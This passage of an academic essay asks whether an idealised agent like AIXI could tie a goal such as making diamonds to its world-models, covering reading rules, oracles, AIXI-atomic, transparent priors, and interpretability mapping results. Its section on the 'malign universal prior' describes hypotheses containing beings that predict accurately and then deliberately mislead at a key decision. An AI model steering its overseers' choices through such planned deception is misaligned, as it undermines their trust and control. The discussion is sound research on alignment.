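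Different hypotheses can also give the same predictions in other ways. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) proves that a non-universal machine can also produce the universal prior from random input. According to *Universal Learning Theory* (2011), a mixture of deterministic sequences is as rich as a mixture of all the semimeasures in Hutter's class. For example, we could model a finite run of coin tosses with one hypothesis that contains a random coin, or with a mixture of hypotheses that each contain a fixed list of results. Both can give the same predictions, but only the first includes a coin toss.

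This shows that prediction doesn't require internal variables, so good prediction is not evidence that an agent has the right ones. Internal variables may still be meaningful, and designers can still use them, as Mennen's formula does.

The odds also depend on the choice of universal machine, because a program's length depends on which operations are basic on that machine. On a machine with a very short instruction for exclusive-or and a long one for printing a register, Q could be two bits shorter than P, which would make the odds 1 to 4 instead of 4 to 1. If a change of machine can alter each program's length by up to 10 bits, it can alter the odds between two programs by a factor of up to $2^{20}$, or about a million.

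Changing the machine has little effect on prediction in the long run. If the shortest program for the true source is 200 bits longer on the new machine, the limit on total squared error rises by only about 69. Sterkenburg points out that the choice of machine can change the probability of any particular sequence by any ratio, but with enough data, the predictions on both machines approach those of the true source. The odds between P and Q, however, never change with the data, so more data does not remove the machine's effect on the diamond count.

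Hutter observes that program lengths differ by a reasonable amount between natural universal machines. Designers who chose such a machine in the hope that it favours sensible programs would be adding their own judgement about which programs are sensible, and they would still need a rule for interpreting those programs.

### Is the obstacle undecidability?

For many questions about programs, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The missing labels might also be uncomputable, in which case a sufficiently powerful hypercomputer could find them and premise 4 would be wrong.

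The most famous of these questions is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost every question about what programs compute. If a property depends only on a program's outputs for its possible inputs, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

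For example, no program can decide, for every given program, whether it ever outputs a 1. For any program H, we can write a new program that runs H, discards its output, and then outputs a 1. The new program outputs a 1 exactly when H stops, so a program that could always decide whether a 1 is ever output would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's output. P and Q have the same output, so any property the theorem covers belongs to both programs or to neither. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the difference between their registers.

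An ordinary computer can determine whether Q's first register holds 1 after ten steps by running Q for ten steps. Determining whether a register in an arbitrary program will *ever* hold 1 is harder, and in general is equivalent to the halting problem. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program stops, could answer that question. But the designers still couldn't learn from either answer whether a 1 in that register stands for a diamond.

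Leike and Hutter measure how much help AIXI would need from such devices. They use the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by difficulty. At each level, a machine can consult a halting oracle for the level below.

| Task | What is sufficient |
|---|---|
| Acting almost optimally in a known, computable environment | An ordinary program that stops |
| Predicting by Solomonoff's method | An ordinary program that keeps revising its answer |
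| Acting almost as well as AIXI | An ordinary program that keeps revising its answer |
| Finding AIXI's exact best action | A program that keeps revising its answer and can consult a halting oracle |

The last row corrects Hutter's earlier description of AIXI as limit-computable, which would mean that revising the answer was enough. Ties cause the difficulty, because two actions whose values agree to a million decimal places may still differ at a later one, and no finite calculation can rule this out. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids the problem because it doesn't have to detect ties.

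No version of AIXI is fully computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Leike and Hutter prove this with an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and the maximum reward forever once it does something else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so AIXI would include it among its hypotheses. AIXI's expected reward from following its own policy would then fall to almost zero, and it would eventually do something else. But AIXI can't depart from its own policy, so it can't be computable.

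These are serious obstacles to building AIXI, and oracles would remove some of them. But in each case the definition already determines the correct answer, and the difficulty is calculating it. In the example of the camera above the table, an oracle could help confirm that the diamond and the photograph have the same value for an agent that scores percepts, but it would not give the agent a reason to choose the diamond.

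An oracle could also confirm that P and Q are equivalent. The designers could write a program that runs both and stops if their outputs ever differ, then ask the oracle whether it stops. The oracle would answer no, so the designers would know for certain that no future percept will distinguish the two programs, but they still wouldn't know which reading rule to use.

According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probabilities, with no chance that the predictions run out. A halting oracle can determine whether a given program ever produces its hundredth percept, but in general it can't determine whether the program will keep producing percepts forever. An oracle one level higher can. The question is still well posed, because each program either keeps producing percepts or doesn't.

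Moving up the hierarchy improves prediction, and there is no highest level. Sterkenburg describes an argument for this that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. With a halting oracle we can build a better predictor, but the same construction gives a sequence that this predictor never learns either. Each higher level makes new sources predictable, but an ordinary program already predicts the output of P and Q perfectly, so a higher level cannot improve that prediction.

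More specialized oracles don't change this. Wyeth and Hutter discuss a version of AIXI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an alignment research group) that uses a "reflective" oracle. Its hypotheses can be as powerful as the agent itself, which is useful when the agent is part of the world it models. But the agent still learns from them only how probable various actions and percepts are.

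The agent could instead search for the reading rule. A computable reading rule is a program, so an agent with unlimited computing power could consider every such rule and give shorter ones more weight, as it does with hypotheses. The correct rule, if it is computable, would be among them. But the probability of a percept depends on the program that predicts it, not on the rule that reads the program. So if the prior treats rules and programs as independent, the data never change the weights of the rules. Suppose there are only two rules, and the first-register rule begins with twice the weight of the counting rule. The expected number of diamonds is then (2 × 0.8 + 1.0)/3, or about 0.87, and it stays there. The full set of rules would also include some that count lumps of graphite, and the percepts alone would give the agent no reason to prefer the diamond rules.

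The designers could add a criterion, such as "use the shortest rule". The search would then be a well-posed problem that an oracle could help solve. But one of the shortest rules returns 0 for every program, and an agent with that rule would have no reason to make diamonds. The designers can't use an oracle to check whether a criterion is the one they wanted.

Hypercomputation therefore does not refute Premise 4. An oracle can answer only a well-defined question, and "Which variable stands for a diamond?" is not yet one, because AIXI's definition gives no condition that a variable must meet to stand for anything. Philosophers have argued that even a complete description of a structure does not settle what its parts refer to, but the designers can at least try defining diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. That definition would be enough for a program that represents atoms and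 bonds in a form the designers can recognize.

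## Would the likeliest programs contain a readable model of the world?

The designers may not have to read every possible program. The universal prior favours short programs, and physicists can describe many kinds of events with a few short equations. After enough camera data, programs that simulate atoms might therefore have most of the weight, and the designers could look for diamonds directly in those simulations.

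### Physics plus a bridging law

A program of this kind has two parts. One calculates the state of the world from a starting state and the laws of physics. The other, the bridging law, locates the agent's camera in that state and converts the light reaching it into bits. If the agent can act, the bridging law also has to feed the agent's motor commands into the simulated world.

Such a program would take an extremely long time to run, but the universal prior doesn't penalize programs for running time. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu compares four programs that could predict what a person will type next.

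| What the program simulates | Describing the starting state | Finding the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person and the immediate surroundings | Very long | Easy |
| The whole Earth | Very long | Harder |
| The whole universe from its beginning | Short | Very hard |
| A different universe in which someone simulates ours | Possibly even shorter | Very hard, unless someone there makes it easy |

Xu thinks the third program could be the shortest, because the universe probably began in a much simpler state than the Earth is in now. A rough count supports this. The Earth contains about $10^{50}$ atoms, so a list of their positions would need more than $10^{50}$ bits. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ cubic metres and has lasted about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds, so about 330 bits are enough to single out one cubic metre at one second. The program also needs bits to describe the camera's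 wiring, and perhaps a great many more to specify the random quantum events that led to this particular Earth, but nobody has calculated that total.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives some support for hoping that such a program would be readable. He finds it intuitively plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamonds has a part that roughly corresponds to atoms. He also notes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, seems computable to any finite precision, in which case AIXI's hypotheses include it. But he expects the correspondence to be convoluted. Atoms would appear in a quantum model the way water appears in a model made of atoms, as a pattern with many borderline cases.

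If the physics hypothesis is right, the designers need a reading rule for only one kind of program instead of every kind. But the prior weights programs only by how short they are, and a shorter program might produce the same data without directly modeling our physics.

### Programs that contain other predictors

Xu illustrates this possibility with an invented programming language, python^10, in which programmers must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The command `print` therefore takes fifty letters. The command `exec` takes forty, and it runs any text in quotation marks as a program, so a programmer can put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. This saves one character when printing "Hello, world!" and far more in a longer program. The shortest version of almost any program in python^10 is therefore an ordinary Python program inside an `exec` command.

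The shortest program for our camera data might also simulate a universe simpler than ours, whose inhabitants work out what our camera will show. Xu's example of a simple universe is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. He allows about 6 bytes for its rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads the output from one cell at long intervals. That makes 16 bytes, although he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable for a universe that gives rise to beings with goals.

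These beings might notice that their universe is simple and conclude that it is one of the hypotheses in other people's universal priors. They would then have a reason to predict those people's data accurately, which would give their universe more weight, and to make a false prediction once an important decision depended on it. Xu argues that this plan adds nothing to the program's length, even though a program that predicts well and later misleads sounds longer than one that only predicts well. The program contains only the simple universe, and the beings think of the plan themselves.

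The beings could also choose their targets. Xu guesses that they would care about between one universe in a million and one in a billion, those whose version of the prior favours the beings, and about one decision in a thousand within those universes. Concentrating on these decisions could increase the beings' weight there by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

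Suppose a program like this predicts the bits from the camera above the table. A rule that counts carbon atoms would return zero if the program simulates the Game of Life, which has no carbon. If the simulated universe has carbon, the rule would count the inhabitants' own diamonds. According to Arbital, a correct rule would have to decode the simulated universe, find the intelligence that makes the predictions, decode its thoughts and look for a concept that resembles diamond. The designers would then have to hope that this intelligence had already worked out how many diamonds are around the agent. It might not have, because it can predict the camera's bits without knowing whether they show a diamond or a photograph of one.

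For counting diamonds, the share of the total weight held by programs with inhabitants matters much more than the inhabitants' motives. A program containing a friendly civilization that predicted our camera out of curiosity would be just as hard to read as one containing a hostile civilization.

### The dispute over their weight

Paul Christiano started this debate with a 2016 blog post arguing that beings of this kind might control the universal prior's predictions. A reply, *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, denies that their programs make up most of the prior. Its main argument is that the beings can't find out which of their actions change the machine's output. They live in the machine's working memory, and the machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape that it never reads, so nothing on that tape affects their world.

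A small machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape can be in 80 situations, and in each it might write a 0, a 1 or nothing. Even if the beings understood everything else about the machine, they would have to choose among $3^{80}$ possible output rules. Specifying the correct one takes about 127 bits, almost exactly the length of Xu's entire 16-byte universe. The post adds that beings who think they exist because their world has matched someone's data have every reason to carry on as before, since any interference could end the match.

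Christiano replied in the comments that the physics hypothesis has the same difficulty. No simple machine happens to copy the bits from a particular camera onto its output tape, so the physics program also needs a complicated output rule. A civilization that wants to be read could arrange things so that a simpler rule would suffice. It could build vast numbers of cameras, arrange matter in clumps the size of stars, control the most energetic events in its universe, or do several of these at once. Christiano conceded that an ordinary camera on the early Earth has some advantages, because it appears earlier in history and has less competition from other interesting structures. He considered these advantages small, but called his overall conclusion tentative.

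Christiano seems right that both programs need an output rule, but his reply doesn't establish which program's rule takes more bits. If one program were only 100 bits shorter, it would have about $10^{30}$ times the weight of the other, and Xu's estimate for the length of a suitable universe ranges from 10 to 1,000 bytes, a spread of almost 8,000 bits. These estimates are too rough to show which kind of program has most of the weight.

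Another objection is that the beings couldn't calculate what they need to know. Their universe is computable and the universal prior isn't, so, as *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out, they could simulate only people who use a computable approximation of it. A useful approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe until intelligent life appears is extremely slow. A commenter answered that influence doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which advice it will trust without building a copy of it. The objection carries some weight for AIXI-tl if its time limit is low enough to exclude these slow programs, but such a limit would also exclude a program that simulates our own universe from its beginning.

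The worry doesn't depend entirely on program lengths either. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* imagines an oracle that people consult about whether to go to war. The oracle reasons that simulations of such moments are easy to run and that there may be millions of them for every real one, so it is probably in a simulation. It may even conclude that the simulation contains nothing except itself and its inputs. Its best hypothesis would then contain no soldiers or farmers, and a diamond would be only a pattern in its input data. According to the post, none of this is likely to matter in practice for some time. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an ideal reasoner's best predictive hypothesis must contain the objects people see around them.

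Designers who don't want to depend on the outcome of this dispute could exclude the unreadable programs from the start.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital describes a version of this remedy called AIXI-atomic. Its hypothetical designers live around 1900 and know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They replace AIXI's programs with simulated universes in their own format, which gives each atom a type number, such as 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. A diamond is then easy to find, because it consists of type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

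The agent works as follows.

1. It considers only universes that consist of classical atoms in this format, and gives each one a prior probability.
2. It uses a fixed bridging law. Every universe contains a single hypercomputer with a webcam, and a simple function turns the simulated light on the webcam into bits.
3. It updates the probabilities on what the real webcam shows, as AIXI does.
4. For each possible action, it counts the diamonds that would exist in each universe over some period and averages the counts by probability. It assumes that it will go on updating and maximizing diamonds in later cycles.
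5. It takes the action with the highest average.

This agent has the function $d$ that AIXI lacked. Arbital also generously assumes that the designers' simulation rules reproduce everything physicists had observed by that time, with arbitrary corrections where classical physics gave wrong answers.

Then the agent's webcam shows the results of a quantum experiment. None of the universes it considers contains nuclei or quantum fields, so none of them represents the real world directly. But classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest remaining hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms in which an enormous computer runs such a simulation and controls the webcam's picture. The agent still predicts well and the hypothesis is still in the readable format, but the readable atoms are now the parts of the computer.

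The new hypothesis changes how the agent compares a diamond with a photograph. A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ carbon atoms, but under this hypothesis, making one changes some numbers in the giant computer's memory and need not add any type-6 atoms with four type-6 neighbours. If it adds none, the real diamond scores no more than the photograph. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe it imagines outside the simulation. According to Arbital, it is unclear what behaviour would result.

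Arbital also describes the failure in terms of what the agent values. Suppose another agent believed in quarks but gave the same fixed utility to every universe made of them. Those universes would add the same amount to the value of every action, so they would never affect the agent's choice. The agent would behave exactly like AIXI-atomic, which gives those universes zero probability. In this sense, AIXI-atomic values only diamonds made of indivisible carbon, which don't exist in our universe.

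People would redefine carbon after such a discovery, but AIXI-atomic has no rule for doing so. Designers today could start from quantum mechanics and avoid this particular failure, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may still find something more fundamental.

### Correct physics can still become hardware

Designers can lose the intended meaning even with a good theory of matter. Suppose they fix the laws of the simulated world with quantum chemistry software, which represents carbon atoms and their bonds well. The learning algorithm searches only for a starting state and a bridging law that stays the same at every step. It can't add new observations as the simulation runs, so the starting state has to contain all the information the predictions need. Since the designers wrote the software, they expect to find the diamonds by inspecting the state at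 any time.

But simulated atoms can form a computer here too. The search can find a starting state in which the atoms make up a machine that runs a different model of the world, along with a bridging law that reads the predictions from the machine's memory. This model can include gravity, which the chemistry software leaves out, and skip details that don't affect the camera, so it can predict better than the chemistry software could by simulating the room atom by atom, as the designers intended. A diamond in the room is then represented by a pattern in the machine's memory, and any simulated carbon the designers find is part of the machine.

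We can state when this happens. Suppose the prior in the readable language also halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit. Let $R$ be the length of the shortest hypothesis that uses the language as intended, and $N$ the length of the shortest program of any kind on an ordinary universal machine. A computer built inside the readable language can run that program at an extra cost of $c$ bits, the length of the computer's description. The intended hypothesis has more weight than this imitation only if

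$$R<N+c$$

The restriction therefore gives readable hypotheses a head start of $c$ bits. If the intended hypothesis gets the physics slightly wrong, it needs extra bits for each exception, so $R$ keeps growing while $N+c$ stays the same. If the head start is 10,000 bits and exceptions add 10 bits per second, the intended hypothesis would lose its advantage in under 17 minutes. After the quantum experiment, AIXI-atomic has no intended hypothesis left, so no head start could be enough.

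The designers might forbid starting states that contain a computer, but they would have to recognize every arrangement of atoms that can act as one. A more reliable restriction is a language that can't express the unwanted hypotheses at all. Convolutional neural networks, which many image-recognition systems use, have a similar restriction. A convolutional layer applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, so training can't make it detect a shape differently in one corner. But a language that restricted hypotheses about the whole world in this way might be unable to express physics that its designers hadn't thought of.

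### A language of causes and categories

Arbital's middle way is a "transparent prior", a prior over hypotheses written in a language that can express any computable data but in which designers know how to find objects, causes and categories. A toy example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly affect which others, and probabilities for each effect. This structure repeats at each time step.

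For the camera above the table, a network might have an arrow from the diamond press to a variable for a diamond, and another from that variable to the image. A variable for a photograph would have its own arrow to the image. A designer can follow the arrows back from the image to find these two possible causes, then define the goal in terms of one of them. Nothing in an ordinary program marks one part of memory as the cause of an output.

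Networks like this can represent any computer with limited memory, since designers can give each memory cell its own variable. So a network can represent a computer that runs an unreadable program. Its arrows would then show how memory cells affect one another, and following them back from the image would lead to a memory cell instead of a stone.

The hope on Arbital is that in a richer language, with objects, causal relations and nested categories, the simplest accurate hypothesis might already include diamond as a category, say number 803,844 in a list that the designers know how to find. For this to work, the language has to make an ordinary description of the world shorter than any imitation, which is the condition $R<N+c$ again. The designers also need a program that can find the right category without knowing its number in advance, and find it again whenever the model changes.

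Arbital proposes testing the idea in stages. In the first, an agent learns a simple network and pursues a goal about the cause of the cause of what it observes. Hibbard's agent, with its one hidden variable, came close to this. Later stages add information that changes the model, and then environments in which several models fit and the target differs between them. Success in the first stage would be little evidence of success in the last, where the language is flexible enough to represent the target in unexpected ways.

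A restricted language may also exclude the true environment from an agent's hypotheses, a case that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses. The agent's predictions still have a useful guarantee. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the agent's total loss, measured by the logarithms of its probabilities, exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most about 10 bits. But the agent may estimate latent variables, which it never observes directly, badly, and it may get the causal structure wrong.

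If the language allowed only one hidden variable between the agent's actions and the image, the best network might merge the diamond and the photograph into a single variable that means "something sparkling in front of the lens". It would predict the image just as well as a network with two variables, but the agent would count a photograph as a diamond. Every restriction that makes hypotheses easier to read also makes it more likely that none of them describes the true world, and then the variables the designers want to read are no longer guaranteed to match what they appear to represent.

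### Models with several levels

People usually recognize diamonds with a high-level model of the world, in which a diamond is an object rather than an arrangement of atoms. Jewellers could do this long before anyone knew about carbon nuclei, and the discovery of nuclei didn't change which stones they sold as diamonds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in such high-level models, which is why people can keep their values when their understanding of physics changes. An agent with a similar model could keep a goal defined at the level where diamonds are objects while it revised the levels below.

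According to Arbital, any realistic diamond maximizer would probably work this way. It would reason about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. But Arbital reports no known proposal for assigning probabilities to models with several levels, even with infinite computing power. *Embedded Agency* also treats this as an open problem.

A solution would need a way to leave most of the lower level unspecified, since an agent can't list every atom in a wing. It would need a language that can express many such models, and a prior over them that evidence can update, because a single model written by hand would have the same weakness as AIXI-atomic. It would also need rules for translating between levels, even though the levels sometimes contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, as when an engineer treats a wing as perfectly smooth,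 or it may show that one of the levels is wrong.

Arbital suggests starting with two levels, and perhaps with half adders, small circuits that add two bits. The circuit has two inputs, a sum and a carry at the higher level, and gates at the lower level, which engineers can arrange in different ways to get the same result. An agent with the goal "make the sum 1" could keep that goal after learning that the gates were arranged differently, provided its model still had a variable for the sum.

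Unlimited computing power removes one reason for a program to have a separate variable for wings or diamonds. An agent with limited power needs a concept such as "wing" because it can't simulate all the atoms, but AIXI can. If a program already simulates the atoms, the extra variable makes it longer without improving its predictions. The universal prior doesn't favor programs that include a higher level of description, so the designers would have to build that level into the language.

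### Does a readable learner stay readable?

Even a successful transparent prior describes only the form of the hypotheses, and what the agent learns may still be too complicated to follow. Wyeth argues this in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which he calls "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but he expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise, so a simple starting point might not make it any safer.

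One of his examples is the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Its training algorithm is fairly simple, but the trained network is extremely complicated. A commenter on the post makes a similar point with the fact that tyres are usually black. Programmers could write every such fact into the source code, but the code would become enormous. Otherwise, the code must be a learning algorithm that finds the facts for itself, which was already true of the language model GPT-3.

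For mathematical support, Wyeth cites a theorem from Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Legg considers predictors that are ordinary programs and always give an answer. A predictor learns a sequence of bits if it eventually stops making mistakes. Complexity is again the length of the shortest program. Legg proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have complexity of at least about $n$, however much time and data it has.

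The proof uses Putnam's construction of a sequence that contradicts the predictor at every step. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a program of little more than 500 bits can generate, so it can't learn every sequence generated by programs of up to 1,000 bits.

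No ordinary program can compute Solomonoff induction, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. The sequence that contradicts every one of its predictions isn't computable either, so Solomonoff induction isn't guaranteed to learn that sequence. Legg contrasts his result with Solomonoff's short definition. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that ideal AIXI must have a complicated definition, although the programs that AIXI finds may be complicated.

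For computable predictors, the theorem is also less discouraging than it sounds. Legg shows that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. For the thousandth bit, that allows about $10^{301}$ steps. The sequences that require complicated predictors are so slow to compute that Legg calls computing them practically impossible. If the world produces our camera data at an ordinary speed, the theorem doesn't imply that predicting the data takes a complicated predictor.

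A program can also be complex without being obscure. Legg constructs a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, and almost all of its length encodes one number, the count of programs of up to $n$ bits that produce endless output. For $n=1{,}000$, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. Nobody could work out that number of programs in practice, but its meaning is clear.

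Wyeth's remaining mathematical arguments need a similar qualification. One uses Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for some problems, every program has a much faster alternative. This is a reason to doubt that an agent will ever settle on a final, optimal form, but it doesn't show that each faster program is harder to read. Another argument is that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, because any pattern in it would allow further compression. That is true of the shortest program's text, but a reading rule can also use the program's state as it runs, which can be highly regular. Six bytes of code for the Game of Life look meaningless to most people, yet they produce a grid on which anyone can see patterns form and move. Similarly, an unreadable program could still produce an orderly crystal in its memory that its designers might recognize by its structure.

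## Can a program's structure alone show what its variables stand for?

People recognize a crystal on a computer screen because its parts are arranged like the atoms in a real one. An agent with unlimited computing power could look for such resemblances in every program. The designers would write a small model with a state for "there is a diamond on the table" and rules for how that state changes. The agent would then try every mapping from a program's internal states to the model's states, and use a mapping that made the two match as its reading rule. AIXI-tl's programs can reach only finitely many states, so its search would be finite. However, the search may find far too many matches.

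### Matches that come too easily

Philosophers first studied this problem in human languages. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "attached part of a rabbit" also fits, since the two are always present together and nobody can point to one without pointing to the other. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the matter, because the linguist must also translate "the same", and if she translates it as "part of the same animal", the rabbit-part translation still fits. Quine concluded that incompatible translations can fit everything the speakers would ever say, and called this the indeterminacy of translation.

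Unlike Quine's linguist, designers can look inside the program. But its structure can also fit too many interpretations. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell claimed that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has the right number of members, as Demopoulos and Friedman describe in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*.

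A matching structure alone does not show what a program's variables stand for. In diamond, a carbon atom is bonded to four others. Any five memory cells have the same structure if we choose one as the centre and define "bonded" as the relation between it and each of the other four. If matching structure were enough, every program with at least five memory cells would represent a piece of diamond.

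Newman answered the objection that this "bond" is an arbitrary list of pairs and not a real relation. If we label the central cell with a Latin letter and the others with Greek letters, "bonded" can mean "has a label from a different alphabet", which is a real relation and gives the same pattern. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had a similar difficulty in his own system, proposed allowing only "natural" relations and treating naturalness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman and call it absurd to regard the result as pure logic. Russell conceded at once, writing to Newman that his own claims about structure had been "either false or trivial" and that he had really been assuming some direct link between perceived and unperceived events, such as closeness in space and time.

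Newman's objection is strongest when the mapping can choose the relations as well as the objects. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* separates two claims that Russell might have made. We know little more than how many objects there are if we know only that some relations with a given structure exist, but we know a great deal if we know the actual structure, up to a renaming of the objects. Designers can have this second kind of knowledge about a program, because they can run it and see which memory cells affect which others. If "bonded" must mean something the program does, such as "moving one of these atoms exerts a force on the other", most sets of five cells no longer qualify.

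### Can a rock run a program?

Causes can also be too easy to match. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument with an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock never repeats its exact physical state, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it. We can call its physical states in the first minute $s_1$, those in the second minute $s_2$, and so on up to $s_7$. If A means "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B means "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", then the rock goes through the states ABABABA.

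Chalmers objects that a machine's rule also covers what the machine would have done in other circumstances. If its surroundings had been slightly different, the rock might have gone from $s_1$ to a state on neither list. An automaton may also have states that it doesn't visit in a particular run, and Putnam's mapping assigns nothing in the rock to those.

Chalmers then finds that a small repair answers both objections. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. Each dial position gives a separate series of clock states, so the mapping can use one series for the automaton's actual run and the others for the states that run never reaches. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every automaton that takes no input, even under the stricter definition.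 Chalmers goes on to develop an account for a different class of automata, and under that account an object must meet very demanding conditions to run a particular one.

AIXI's programs do take input, and a reading rule has to work in futures that follow different actions, so a mapping that fits only a single run is useless. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker form of Putnam's claim, that any open system goes through the states of one particular run over a limited time. This weaker claim doesn't help the search much, since it covers only one run.

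But one system can meet a strict condition for several automata at once, a problem that Shagrir raises for theories of this kind in *computation implementation cognition*. Suppose the program flips one bit at every press, and its lamp is in a room without a camera. Whether we read 1 or 0 as "on", the program describes a lamp that switches with every press, whatever the agent does.

A limit on the length of the mapping would exclude the rock. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* notes that even the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... can "run" any computation if we pair each number with a step, but the pairing only lists the steps. For an automaton with 1,024 states, the list needs ten bits per step, so at one step per minute it grows by 14,400 bits a day. A mapping for a real machine stays the same length however long the machine runs.

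We can estimate how strictly the designers must limit the length of a mapping. Suppose their model is so detailed that an arbitrary mapping has a $2^{-1000}$ chance of fitting it. There are about $2^{200}$ mappings of up to 200 bits, so the chance that any of them fits by accident is about $2^{-800}$, and a success would be strong evidence of a real match. With mappings of up to 2,000 bits, we should expect about $2^{1000}$ accidental successes. More computing power lets the designers search longer mappings, so each success becomes less informative unless they limit the length.

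Chalmers doesn't rely on simplicity, because he sees no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states. He needs an objective one because whether something has a mind should not depend on how we choose to describe it. Designers can do without an objective line and pick a language in which to measure length. But in the lamp example, a length limit can't choose between "1 means on" and "0 means on", because they are equally short.

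### The same problem in neural networks

Even mappings less contrived than Putnam's can fit too well. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out which algorithms a trained neural network uses. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a theory of this work meant to guard against "just-so" stories. In this theory, an algorithm describes the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if anything can count as the corresponding part.

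One of their tasks is to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for the task has one internal variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the order of the two names or reverses it. To look for this variable, the researchers run the network on a second sentence with the other order. They take the part of the network's internal state that they think holds the variable and copy it into the run on the first sentence. The intervention has worked if the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would.

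Choosing the part to transplant requires an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the network's internal state in new coordinates. Most researchers use linear maps, which here can only rotate or reflect the state. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
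- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm calculates them.
- The network solves the task.

The map has so much freedom because of the second and third conditions. The internal state still identifies the sentence, so a sufficiently powerful map can compute what the algorithm would answer after the transplant. Some internal state produces that answer, so the map can put the network into that state, which means the algorithm is in the map rather than in the network.

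The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so the researchers also trained some. They began with a small three-layer network that decides whether the vectors in two pairs match in both pairs or differ in both. They tested it against an algorithm that first checks each pair separately. With linear maps, the success rate of the transplants fell sharply in the third layer. With a more complex, non-linear map, it was almost perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map succeeded more than 80% of the time.

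For the sentences about names, they used language models from the Pythia series, with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

| Network | Solves the task? | Transplants with complex maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, any size | No | Perfect |
| Trained, 31 or 70 million parameters | No | Less successful than with random weights |
| Trained, 160 or 410 million parameters | Yes | Near-perfect |

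The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments succeeded even when it did not. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would conclude that untrained networks use a neat algorithm to identify the recipient of a gift.

Some of the results are less discouraging. One algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first vector, stayed at about 50% in the small network whatever map the researchers tried, though they suspect their maps were too weak. Maps trained on some names also failed on sentences with other names, so testing on unfamiliar data can reveal that a map has only memorized its examples. With linear maps, success in the largest language model rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would expect if the model were really learning the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Linear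 maps are a good choice only if networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always.

AIXI's designers would have even less information to work from, since nothing limits how a program represents a diamond. The transplant test also measures success by the network's output. If a lamp is in a room without a camera, the output is the same whether the transplant changed the right variable, the wrong one or neither.

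### Matching a description

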